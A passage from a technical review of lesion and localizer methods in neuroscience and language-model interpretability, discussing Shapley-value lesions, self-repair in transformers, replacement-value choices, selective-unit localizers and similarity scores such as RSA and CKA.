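The combined analysis therefore gave the self-connection a high positive value and the connection from −4 a large negative one. It ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons. Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how each pair of connections interacts by taking the pair's joint contribution and subtracting what each contributes while the other is lesioned. For i and j this gives 0.1 − 0 − (−0.7) = 0.8, a strong positive interaction. The two connections into neuron 0 had the strongest positive interaction in the network.

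Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave a biased picture. That is fair for the connections, where the wiring independently supports the combined analysis, but less clearly so for neuron 0. Lesioning that neuron always removes the inhibition and the harmful input together, so the explanation for the two connections does not explain why the neuron itself should rank first. The single lesion also correctly shows that little will happen if neuron 0 fails. A Shapley value averages over networks that have lost, on average, half of their other units, and few practical questions concern such networks.

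Averaging can also hide the interaction that combined lesions are meant to detect. We can't tell from j's value of −0.3 that its effect is either 0.1 or −0.7, depending on i. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that the values measure how much a part contributes, not what it computes. They found the mechanism by examining the wiring around the parts the analysis had singled out. They advise researchers to use single lesions, together with other methods, more for testing specific hypotheses than for mapping functions.

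### Planted answers in stroke data

Hilgetag's group later tested lesion analysis on cases where they had set the right answer. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) worked out how much of each of 41 brain areas the stroke had destroyed in 581 patients. They then invented a brain function and chose the area or areas that produce it. They calculated each patient's score on this function from the patient's real damage, and checked whether four methods could recover the responsible areas.

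Two of the methods consider one area at a time. Lesion-symptom correlation measures how damage to an area correlates with the score, and lesion-symptom mapping compares patients with and without damage there. The other two methods consider all areas together. One trains a model to predict the score and measures how much worse the prediction gets without each area, and the other estimates each area's Shapley value.

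The researchers simulated 50 pairs of areas and 41 functions that each depend on a single area. In the graded versions, a single area's score is the fraction of it that is intact. For two areas with intact fractions x and y, the score is xy if they work in synergy, (x + y)/2 if they are "redundant", and 2xy/(x² + y²) if they inhibit each other. The all-or-none versions treat each area as either intact or lesioned. The table gives accuracy, the percentage of areas that each method correctly classified as responsible or not.

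| Invented function | Correlation | Mapping | Prediction | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, all-or-none | 33 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| One area, graded | 29 | 46 | 96 | 95 |
| Two areas, all-or-none, synergy | 22 | 35 | 100 | 100 |
| Two areas, all-or-none, redundant | 39 | 47 | 98 | 93 |
| Two areas, all-or-none, inhibition | 41 | 47 | 95 | 95 |
| Two areas, graded, synergy | 19 | 33 | 53 | 59 |
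| Two areas, graded, redundant | 19 | 33 | 52 | 64 |
| Two areas, graded, inhibition | 23 | 45 | 79 | 94 |

The one-at-a-time methods do badly even when a single area is responsible, because a stroke tends to destroy all the areas that one artery supplies. An uninvolved area can then appear responsible because it is usually damaged along with the area that is. Correcting for total lesion size raised the accuracy of lesion-symptom mapping to 71 per cent in the all-or-none case and 62 per cent in the graded one. A researcher who switches off one unit of an artificial network does not have this problem, because nothing else is damaged. These low scores therefore do not show how often single lesions give misleading results in networks.

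The joint methods were much better overall, but Zavaglia and colleagues' description of them as "largely reliable" fits the graded pairs less well. For one pair, examined separately because of its possible role in spatial neglect, the graded redundant model gave accuracies of 26 and 33 per cent, close to the 29 per cent of lesion-symptom mapping. The more likely reason is a lack of data, since 581 patients cover a tiny part of the possible combinations of damage and the Shapley method has to predict the scores for the rest. Interaction between the areas cannot be the reason, because the model is an average of x and y, which contains no interaction. Even so, in the graded pairs the joint methods assigned only 8 to 21 per cent of the total contribution to wrong areas, compared with 87 to 89 per cent for the other two methods.

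### Compensation

The simulated patients had no chance to recover, whereas real brains change after damage. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed how much this matters in zebra finches. A brain area called Nif sends input to another, HVC, which researchers believe generates the timing of the bird's song. When the team silenced Nif with a drug, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. Other birds, which lost Nif permanently, began to sing again two days later without any practice in between, and their songs were much as before.

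Song therefore does not require Nif. To find out why silencing it was so harmful, the team recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. HVC's activity dropped sharply, then recovered along with the song over hours and days. The sudden loss of input had stopped HVC from functioning normally. Rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, showed the same contrast. Silencing their motor cortex ruined their performance, but rats with permanent damage there performed well when tested days later.

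An artificial network with fixed weights cannot recover from a lesion, so every lesion of it resembles the drug more than the permanent damage. Later layers receive input unlike any in training and may fail at their own tasks, which makes the lesioned part seem more important than it is. Retraining the network after the lesion would be the closest equivalent to recovery, but the retrained network might solve the task in a new way.

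Redundancy causes the opposite error. *Methods matter*, a primer on temporary and permanent lesions in animals, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which can each trigger eye movements. Permanent loss of either one causes only a temporary deficit, but loss of both causes a lasting one. Hu and colleagues describe a similar comparison in mice that had to remember a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain, its activity quickly returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return before the mouse had to move. Together, these results indicate that either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which a lesion of one side alone could not have shown.

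In language models, compensation happens within a single run, without any change to the weights. The standard example comes from GPT-2 Small, an early model with 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", and three heads known as name movers contribute heavily to that prediction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the margin of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads compensate for most of the loss, as their direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and these backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

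Researchers call this *self-repair*. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it when they removed whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might have taught a model to cope with losses. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads and measured the effects on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, they count the missing 0.3 as self-repair. They found some self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

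Part of the repair is a by-product of rescaling. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the sum of its components' outputs by a measure of the sum's size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the division leaves the remaining outputs larger than they would otherwise be. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of the self-repair.

Researchers disagree about the rest. Gong and colleagues write of dormant backups that become active when the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to be activated. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two units in each model carried just over half of the verdict. Then they turned this signal down in steps and measured what units further along contributed to the verdict:

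contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict), and "own" and γ are constants for each unit. A backup that switches on at some value of λ would produce a bend, but the measurements lay close to a straight line. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 units *counterweights*. A typical counterweight works against the verdict in the intact model. Lesioning the main units removes this opposition, which looks as if the counterweight had started to help.

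The evidence comes mainly from one task and from units chosen because their weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the straight line, all of them counterweights. Gong and colleagues' figures also fit a graded response better than a switch, because their backup heads already contributed to the margin before the lesion and contributed more with each further name mover removed.

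Opposition of this kind is common in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The correction depends on the strength of the previous layer's output, so lesioning one layer also changes what the next one does, and the measured effect includes both the loss of the first layer and the change in the second. GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the self-repair in the name-mover experiments.

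### What to put in place of the missing part

A surgeon can take tissue out of a brain, but when a researcher "removes" part of a network, the later layers still receive some number in its place. Researchers usually substitute zero, the part's average output, or its output on some other input (*resampling*). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary, because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for the model.

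Ahmad and colleagues give a formula for what each choice does to a unit that distinguishes true from false statements. If m is the midpoint between the unit's activations on a statement and on its opposite, Δ is its activation on the opposite minus that on the statement, and v is the replacement value, then the signal strength after the lesion is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a unit's activation is 6 for "The capital of France is Paris" and 4 for "The capital of France is Rome". For the true statement, m is 5 and Δ is −2. Replacing the activation with 5 gives λ = 0, so the unit no longer signals either verdict. Replacing it with 4 gives −1, the normal signal for "false". Replacing it with zero gives −5, which is five times the normal signal for "false". For the false statement, Δ is 2 and replacing the activation with zero gives +5, which strengthens the correct verdict. Setting the unit to zero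 would therefore impair the model on true statements and might help it on false ones.

The average output is neutral over the whole set of statements but not for each one, and the effect of resampling depends on which other input supplies the value. The choice of replacement can matter a lot in tests of whole circuits. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a test that kept only the components of a circuit and replaced everything else. The model's prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases when the replacement was zero and in 3 per cent when it was resampled. The higher figure does not reflect a better circuit, because zeroing the rest of the model also removes the components that normally oppose the prediction.

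The choice of replacement value can even create a finding. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed to work slightly better on the range of inputs they were extracted from, as if they were specialised. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampling and in none with average values. With zeros, it disappeared or, in two models, reversed.

Combined lesions have the same problem, because v(S) depends on what the researcher chooses as the output of the lesioned units. Replacing their outputs with those from a matched prompt is the easiest choice to interpret, since the researcher knows how the two prompts differ. For other lesions, a result that appears with only one kind of replacement is probably caused by that replacement.

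### Combined lesions in large models

The number of possible combinations doubles with every additional unit. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 Small allow 4,096 combinations, and all 144 heads in the model allow about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers using combined lesions on language models therefore have to choose larger units, test only a sample of the combinations, or ask a narrower question.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, combined large units with sampling to study Mixtral 8x7B. Each of the model's 32 layers contains eight sub-networks called experts, and a router picks two of them for each word or word fragment. They estimated Shapley values for all 256 experts from 1,000 random orders, which took just under nine days on one high-end graphics processor. The tasks were arithmetic, identifying languages and naming countries' capitals. For capitals,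 the first and last layers contributed most and the middle layers very little, whereas arithmetic relied heavily on the middle layers.

They then used the arithmetic values to choose which experts to remove, and tested the model on a different set of school mathematics problems. The intact model solved about 65 per cent of them. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values reduced accuracy by 14 per cent, removing a single expert with a high value did about as much harm, and removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. The values predicted the effects of new lesions on a new task, but a ranking based on 256 single lesions might have predicted them too, with a small fraction of the computation.

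Shapley values can be approximated with fewer measurements by considering only single units and pairs, as *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) does for attention heads. A head's credit is what it adds to a fully lesioned network, plus half of its interaction with each of the other heads. In the example with i and j, this gives 0 + 0.4 for i and −0.7 + 0.4 for j, which are the exact Shapley values because there are no other units. With 12 heads, the approximation requires 79 combinations instead of 4,096. It ignores interactions among three or more heads, so it could be inaccurate where several heads can substitute for one another.

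Gong and colleagues narrow the question instead. They take a set of important components that someone has already identified, such as the three name movers, and look for the components that matter more once that set is gone:

score(u) = size of u's effect with the set removed − size of u's effect with the set intact

This takes only two tests per candidate, however many components are in the set. Single lesions can't distinguish a backup that does nothing while the main heads work from a head that never does anything. In GPT-2 Small, the score ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for single lesions and 50 per cent for chance. The figure fell to about 40 per cent when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the method doesn't just pick out heads that react to any disturbance.

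Results elsewhere were weaker. Across twelve further tests on four kinds of head, the score's average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12. In all eight other models, heads selected by the score were better additions to an incomplete circuit than random heads, but they were better than the next-best heads of the same type, a stronger comparison, in only five. The method also depends on a starting set that someone has to identify by other means.

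## Whether selective units do the work they seem to do

Researchers cannot lesion every combination of parts in a large model, so many of them use selectivity to choose which parts to lesion. For example, if a unit is much more active on stories about false beliefs than on other stories, they might guess that it helps the model answer questions about beliefs. With a localizer, they make that guess for thousands of units at once. But a unit's response, like information that a probe can decode, may play no part in the network's behaviour.

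### Selectivity and importance

Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether more selective units matter more in networks that classify images. They compared *class selectivity*, or how much a unit's response varies between classes such as cats and lorries, with the damage from lesions. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the rank correlation was −0.428, so the more selective parts tended to matter less. Almost all of this negative relationship came from the early layers. In later layers, selectivity and importance were unrelated.

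*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reviews other lesion studies, whose results conflict. One team confirmed the result for single units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when it removed many units together. Another found that removing units selective for linguistic features harmed language networks more than removing less selective ones. A third removed a well-known "sentiment neuron", and the network still labeled sentiment almost as well as before. Redundancy probably explains some of the conflict.

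Lesions also can't show whether a network needs selective units in the first place, because the network was trained with those units in place. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos therefore intervened on training. In simplified form, they changed the quantity that training minimises to

classification error + penalty × average selectivity of the units

The resulting networks were much less selective but usually performed about as well, and some performed better. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), however, reports that selectivity does matter during the first passes through the training data. Selective units may therefore help a network learn something that it later does by other means.

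Newer work on language models points to the same conclusion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) looked for the single units most selective for concepts such as Paris. Forcing one of these units to stay active degraded the text but didn't make the model write about the concept. Adding a pattern of activity spread over many units did, and turned a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower.

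Wu and colleagues also found that much of the selectivity was due to chance. They measured selectivity by d′, the difference between a unit's average responses to two sets of inputs, expressed in standard deviations. In one representative model, d′ was about 6 on the sentences used to choose the units and about 2 on new sentences. On the new sentences, several concepts scored below the level reached by meaningless pseudo-concepts. Anyone who picks the best of many thousands of units will pick some that scored well only by chance on the sentences used to choose them.

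### A language network in language models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied a standard localizer for the brain's language areas to ten language models.

1. Present 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 non-words, such as "LUT REE UMLY".
2. Record the output of every transformer block. Each coordinate of this output counts as a unit, so a model with 32 blocks and 4,096 coordinates per block has 131,072 units.
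3. For each unit, compute a contrast between sentences and non-words.
4. Keep the k per cent of units with the highest contrast. The team used 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 per cent.
5. Set these units to zero and test the model on language tasks.
6. Do the same with an equal number of units drawn at random from the rest, and average over three draws.

The contrast in the third step is Welch's t-statistic:

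t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the unit's activation size on the two sets, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli in each set. The value is high when the unit consistently responds more to sentences.

The tests were SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which cover mainly grammar, and GLUE, which covers broader comprehension. Averaged over the ten models and the three benchmarks, the published scores come to:

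| Share of units lesioned | Language units (score, %) | Random units (score, %) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.25% | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues report that lesioning 0.125 per cent of units had an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.8 for language units and 0.1 for random ones. The effect varied a lot between models. Gemma-2B lost 24 points when 46 units were lesioned, while LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct lost less than 2 points when 163 were. After the 1 per cent lesion, six of the ten models scored below 57 per cent on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B repeated "fool" when its language units were lesioned, but still produced "the lazy dog" when random units were lesioned instead.

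So the selected units matter, as a group, far more than random ones do, but this does not show that they are specific to language. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they found no such separation in the models. The study shows no double dissociation, because a model that has lost these units cannot process its instructions and so fails every task given in words.

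Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suggest that outlier units could explain the damage. Language models contain a few units with activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and storing their values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. If the localizer picks up such units, setting them to zero would ruin its performance too, whatever their function.

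Hanna and colleagues do not report checking whether the language units were outliers. Large activations alone do not produce a high t-statistic, because it divides by the unit's own variability. But one of the random lesions suggests that the worry is reasonable. Lesioning a random 1 per cent of units lowered Gemma-2B's score by more than nine points and every other model's by less than three, possibly because some of the draws included a few units that the model could not do without. A fairer comparison would use random units that match the language units in typical activation as well as in number.

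### Theory of mind and mathematics

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried two more localizers from neuroscience on ten instruction-tuned models. The first is for *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. It contrasts 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about photographs, maps or signs that have gone out of date. The second is for the brain's *multiple demand network*, which is active in difficult tasks of many kinds. It contrasts 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones. The team lesioned the top 1 per cent of units from each localizer.

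The results for one model, Phi-3.5-Mini, show why lesions of random units are needed as a control. In the test stories, somebody moves an object, and the correct answer is the place where another character thinks it is. If that character missed the move, the belief is false. Lesioning the theory-of-mind units cut Phi's accuracy on false beliefs from 51 to 18 per cent and raised its accuracy on true beliefs from 86 to 98 per cent. Lesioning random units gave almost the same results, 18 and 97 per cent, so the drop is not evidence that Phi selectively lost a capacity to represent false beliefs. Probably almost any lesion of this size makes Phi answer with the object's real location, which is the correct answer when the belief is true.

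The ten models averaged 64.9 per cent on this test before any lesion, 60.0 after the theory-of-mind lesion and 60.1 after random lesions. On mathematics questions, the corresponding averages were 37.5, 34.3 and 35.7. AlKhamissi and colleagues saw signs of specialised units in four models for theory of mind and three for mathematics. Three intact models scored close to chance, 50 per cent, on the two-option belief questions, so they had no measurable ability for a lesion to impair and could hardly have shown signs of specialised units.

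Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested the same two localizers more stringently in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They used 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Three benchmarks covered theory of mind (231, 686 and 642 questions), and three covered mathematics and visual reasoning (4,914, 1,500 and 540). They lesioned the top 1 per cent of units in the ranking, the bottom 1 per cent, and 15 random draws.

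Lesioning the top units did not reduce performance significantly more than lesioning the controls. On the largest mathematics benchmark, lesioning the bottom units reduced performance significantly more than lesioning either the top or the random ones. When Jamaa and colleagues then lesioned the hard-sum units, performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks fell more than when they lesioned the theory-of-mind units.

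The result for the bottom units is less strange than it sounds, because these units may well take part in arithmetic. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least activated, but the formula for t puts units with the most negative values at the bottom, and those units respond reliably more to easy sums than to hard ones. Units with t near zero would have been a better example of uninvolved units.

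The cross-test is stronger evidence against specialisation. Lesioning the units chosen for arithmetic impaired theory of mind more than lesioning the theory-of-mind units did. The claim that the latter are specialised for theory of mind would therefore fail even if lesioning them had done more damage than lesioning random units. The result also rules out a double dissociation, which would require the arithmetic lesion to leave theory of mind largely intact.

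Part of the trouble may be that 20 stories are too few. If a unit's average activation is 3 on one set of stimuli and 1 on the other, with a standard deviation of 2 on both, t is about 11 with 240 stimuli in each set but only about 2.2 with 10. If activations are roughly normally distributed, about 2,500 of 131,072 units would exceed 2.2 by chance even if none of them distinguished the two kinds of story, and the top 1 per cent contains only 1,310 units. Many of the theory-of-mind units may therefore have been selected by chance. This explanation is less plausible for the mathematics localizer, which had 100 stimuli per set.

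In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to help write 100 new stimuli per condition. Their four localizers cover false beliefs, communicative intentions, economic games and moral judgement. They also added a stricter selection method, adapted from neuroscience, that uses several contrasts together. With this larger set, they report causal evidence for theory-of-mind units, whereas the ten-story version had yielded little.

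Tsvilodub and colleagues hypothesize that models use shared mechanisms for theory of mind and for *pragmatics*, the interpretation of what a speaker means beyond the literal words. They therefore expected a lesion to impair both, rather than to find a double dissociation. General damage to the model would also impair both, so testing the hypothesis depends heavily on finding an unrelated task that the lesion does not impair. For this reason, they ran exploratory tests on analogies and on keeping track of objects. They call their overall evidence suggestive.

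### Units for grammar

A narrower contrast avoids some of these problems. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) compared grammatical sentences with minimally different ungrammatical ones. They tested 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models, with 1,000 sentence pairs per phenomenon, and kept the top 1 per cent of units for each.

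They first checked whether the selection was stable. The units selected from two halves of the pairs for the same phenomenon overlapped by 63 to 95 per cent on average, depending on the phenomenon. When they instead used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to 1.03 per cent, about the level expected by chance. This control also bears on the worry about outliers, because if units with huge activations were selected whatever the contrast, they should have appeared in both halves here too.

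They chose the units to lesion using one half of the pairs and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drops were also larger than for random lesions when activations were replaced with their averages instead of zero. The effect varied widely between models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, while the other five models lost 3.9 on average, including DeepSeek, which lost only 0.76.

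The advantage over random units also depends on how many units the researcher removes. The study's first version, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), reports a drop of 5.34 points for selected units and 0.97 for random ones when k is 0.5 per cent, but 15.17 and 12.72 when k is 5 per cent. Most of the damage at 5 per cent therefore comes from losing so many units of any kind, which makes a localizer result for a single value of k hard to interpret.

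A minor finding of the study bears directly on the older dispute about selectivity. For some phenomena, the study identified nearly the same units every time, but lesioning those units did not reliably do more damage than lesioning the units identified for less consistent phenomena. How dependably units respond to a phenomenon was again a poor predictor of how much the model's performance depends on them.

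In the comparison between phenomena that the title refers to, overlapping sets of units responded to agreement between subject and verb ("the keys are"), between determiner and noun ("these keys") and between a reflexive pronoun and its antecedent. Each type of agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent of its units with the other types and 6 to 8 per cent with phenomena other than agreement. When the team only swapped nouns or verbs for others of similar length and frequency, the units that responded to the swap overlapped with the agreement units by 13 per cent. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to odd wording in general.

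The researchers tested each set of units only on its own phenomenon, so the study cannot show a double dissociation. Testing for one would require lesioning the units for subject-verb agreement and testing quantifiers, such as "every" and "few", then lesioning the quantifier units and testing agreement. The researchers describe their analyses as mainly correlational.

### Form and function

Hanna and colleagues did compare tasks in both directions, though with circuits instead of localizers. They wanted to know whether language models separate *formal* competence (getting the words and grammar right) from *functional* competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation). They chose five tasks of each kind, such as completing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" (formal) and "France, whose capital," with "Paris" (functional).

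For each task in each of five models, they searched for the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. They scored performance by

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the score of the full model, m_C is the score when everything outside the circuit takes its values from a contrasting prompt, and m_∅ is the score when the whole model runs on the contrasting prompt. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it adds nothing.

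The circuits shared few connections. The median overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. This gives little support to the idea of a single region for formal language. The use of words in functional tasks does not fully explain their overlap with formal tasks. In one model, the team added a task of bare sums such as "25 + 3 =" and another that repeats random symbols, and both overlapped with the formal tasks about as much as other functional tasks did.

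Hanna and colleagues got a more favourable result from a second measure, in which they ran each circuit on the other tasks and computed F again. The median F was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between tasks of different kinds. The two groups separated more clearly when the team built circuits from whole components or single units instead of connections.

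This resembles a double dissociation but falls short of one. The experiment shows that a formal circuit is not sufficient for functional tasks, and that a functional circuit is not sufficient for formal ones. A double dissociation would show that each kind of task can survive the loss of the other's circuit, which may be false even if neither circuit is sufficient for the other's tasks. All ten circuits included every MLP block in the model, so removing any of them completely would probably make the model fail at every task. A formal circuit that recovers only 11 per cent of the performance on another formal task is also not a general-purpose mechanism for formal language.

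### One language against another

Comparing two languages gives a cleaner test, because a model that loses one can still show its abilities in the other. Wu and colleagues located language-selective units in 17 models, lesioned them, and measured how much worse each model became at predicting new sentences in each language. They found structure specific to a language, but the lesions affected the languages unevenly.

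They had ranked units by *attribution*, which multiplies a unit's activation by the rate at which the prediction error changes with it. When they instead ranked units by the difference in activation between the two languages, much as a localizer does, the asymmetry between the languages reversed. A researcher who used only one of these rankings could have confidently reported an asymmetry in either direction, depending on which ranking they used.

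Lesioning parameters or directions sometimes gives clearer separations. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes lesions of the top 1 per cent of parameters in a "core" region and in three language-specific regions. Removing the core made the model's predictions worse by several orders of magnitude, while the language-specific lesions had more selective effects.

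*LangFIR* (2026) describes a test on directions in a layer's activity, each of which can involve many units. If d is a direction of length 1 and x is the layer's activity, the lesion replaces x with

x′ = x − (d · x)d

which removes only the part of x that lies along d. Removing two such directions per language from a layer of Llama 3.1 8B harmed predictions in the target language and had negligible effects on the others. For any two languages that both follow this pattern, the result amounts to a double dissociation. English did not follow it, as removing its directions changed almost nothing in most layers. The researchers suggest that information specific to English may be entangled with general concepts.

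### Artificial aphasias

All of these experiments mainly measure how much ability a lesioned model loses. Neurologists also look at the kinds of errors a patient makes. In *aphasia*, the loss of language after brain damage, one patient may speak haltingly and leave out small grammatical words, while another speaks fluently but makes little sense. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, applied this approach to five models with about a billion parameters each, from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families.

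The team lesioned one weight matrix in one layer at a time, without selecting units, by setting 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the matrix's weights to zero. There were seven kinds of matrix. The query and key matrices determine which earlier positions an attention head draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what information it passes along. The gate, up and down matrices make up the feed-forward block, or MLP. Each lesioned model answered 20 prompts, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the answers for 21 symptoms from the Text Aphasia Battery. The team scored 112,426 answers and based its main comparisons on the 44,527 records that remained after it removed duplicates.

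Feed-forward lesions produced at least one symptom in 59.4 per cent of answers and attention lesions in 56.8 per cent. Feed-forward lesions led relatively more often to unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off the topic, while attention lesions led relatively more often to errors of sound structure and fluency. The feed-forward matrices are larger, so lesioning the same percentage removes more weights, but the difference in symptom types remained when the team compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms.

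This pattern is crossed but weak. The overall distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 when the lesion removed the whole matrix. Both kinds of damage produced every class of symptom, so the study does not show a double dissociation in the strict sense. Roll and colleagues also cite David Plaut and Tim Shallice, who showed in 1993 that graded damage to a small network can produce crossed deficits even if the network has no separate modules. A double dissociation is evidence that two tasks depend on different things to different degrees, but those things need not be separate parts.

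In a larger model with 7 billion parameters, however, lesioning a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, perhaps because other layers compensated. When the team lesioned several layers together and removed a quarter of the weights, damage to the gate matrices led to repetition loops in 41 per cent of answers, compared with 2 per cent for damage to the key matrices. This difference is far larger than the one in the smaller model, but it goes in only one direction.

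Earlier studies had reported that lesioned models reproduce recognised types of human aphasia. Roll and colleagues compared their models with 6,000 samples of human speech, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia, and found some resemblances but much larger differences. Lesioned models fell into repetition loops in 43 per cent of answers, against 11 per cent of the human samples. Word-finding failures appeared in 0.3 per cent of the models' answers and 22 per cent of the human samples. Some of the repetition comes from a setting that makes the model always choose its most probable next word. But in a subset labelled by experts, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, and none of the 255 model texts did.

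### What a localizer claim needs

Suppose that a researcher claims to have located the units that a model uses to recall capitals. The following invented figures would support the claim:

| Units lesioned | Drop on capitals (points) | Drop on currencies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital units | 30 | 4 |
| Currency units | 5 | 25 |
| Matched random units | 3 | 3 |

The *random units* in the last row show how much damage any lesion of this size does. They should match the selected units in number, layer and typical activation, and should be drawn enough times to show how much the damage varies. Without this row, the 30-point drop might only mean that the model is fragile.

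The currency units come from a *competing localizer*. Because they respond strongly to a similar kind of question, they are a much better test of whether the capital units are special than random units, most of which may do little in any task.

The researcher also needs *held-out stimuli*. The prompts used to measure the damage must differ from those used to select the units, preferably in both their wording and the countries they mention. Repeating the selection with new prompts should identify mostly the same units.

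The *second task* provides the right-hand column. It has to be about as hard as the first, and the intact model must do well enough on both tasks that a lesion could lower its scores. If the capital lesion had also lowered the score on currencies by 30 points, the units might be involved in recalling facts, understanding questions, or anything else that both tasks require.

Even these figures would not show that selectivity is a good guide to importance, because a handful of the capital units might account for the whole effect. Leavitt and Morcos recommend testing a more demanding prediction, that the damage from lesioning a unit should be proportional to its selectivity. They would also compare single units with directions that combine many units. If removing such a direction does more damage than removing the most selective units, the localizer has been used to look for the mechanism in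 the wrong place.

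## Whether similarity scores can identify the right model

Localizers and lesions test claims about particular parts of a network. Researchers also make claims about whole systems, for example that a vision network recognises objects the way a brain does, or that two networks compute in similar ways. They usually support these claims by giving both systems the same inputs and scoring how similar their activity is. The score is evidence about mechanism only if a system with the right mechanism tends to score higher than systems with wrong ones.

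### Three similarity scores

*Linear prediction* measures how well weighted sums of one system's activations reproduce the other's. Let X be a table of the candidate network's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let y be the responses of one unit or neuron in the target system. The researcher finds the weights β that minimise

|y − Xβ|² + λ|β|²

where λ penalises large weights. The unit's score is the correlation between Xβ and y on images left out of the fitting, and researchers usually report the median over all target units. Brain-Score uses this method for its neural tests.

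Representational similarity analysis needs no fitting. Its score is the rank correlation between the two systems' tables of dissimilarities:

RSA = rank correlation (dissimilarities in system A, dissimilarities in system B)

Suppose that network A has two units, network B has one, and both process three images:

| Image | Activations in A | Activation in B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 3, 0 | 2 |
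| Lorry | 3, 4 | 9 |

With distance as the measure of dissimilarity, the tables are:

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 3 | 1 |
| Dog and lorry | 4 | 7 |
| Cat and lorry | 5 | 8 |

Both networks put the pairs in the same order, so the score is 1, the maximum. Three distances have only six possible orders, so unrelated networks would get this score about one time in six. Real studies use far more images.

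*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is closely related to RSA but works directly on the activations:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

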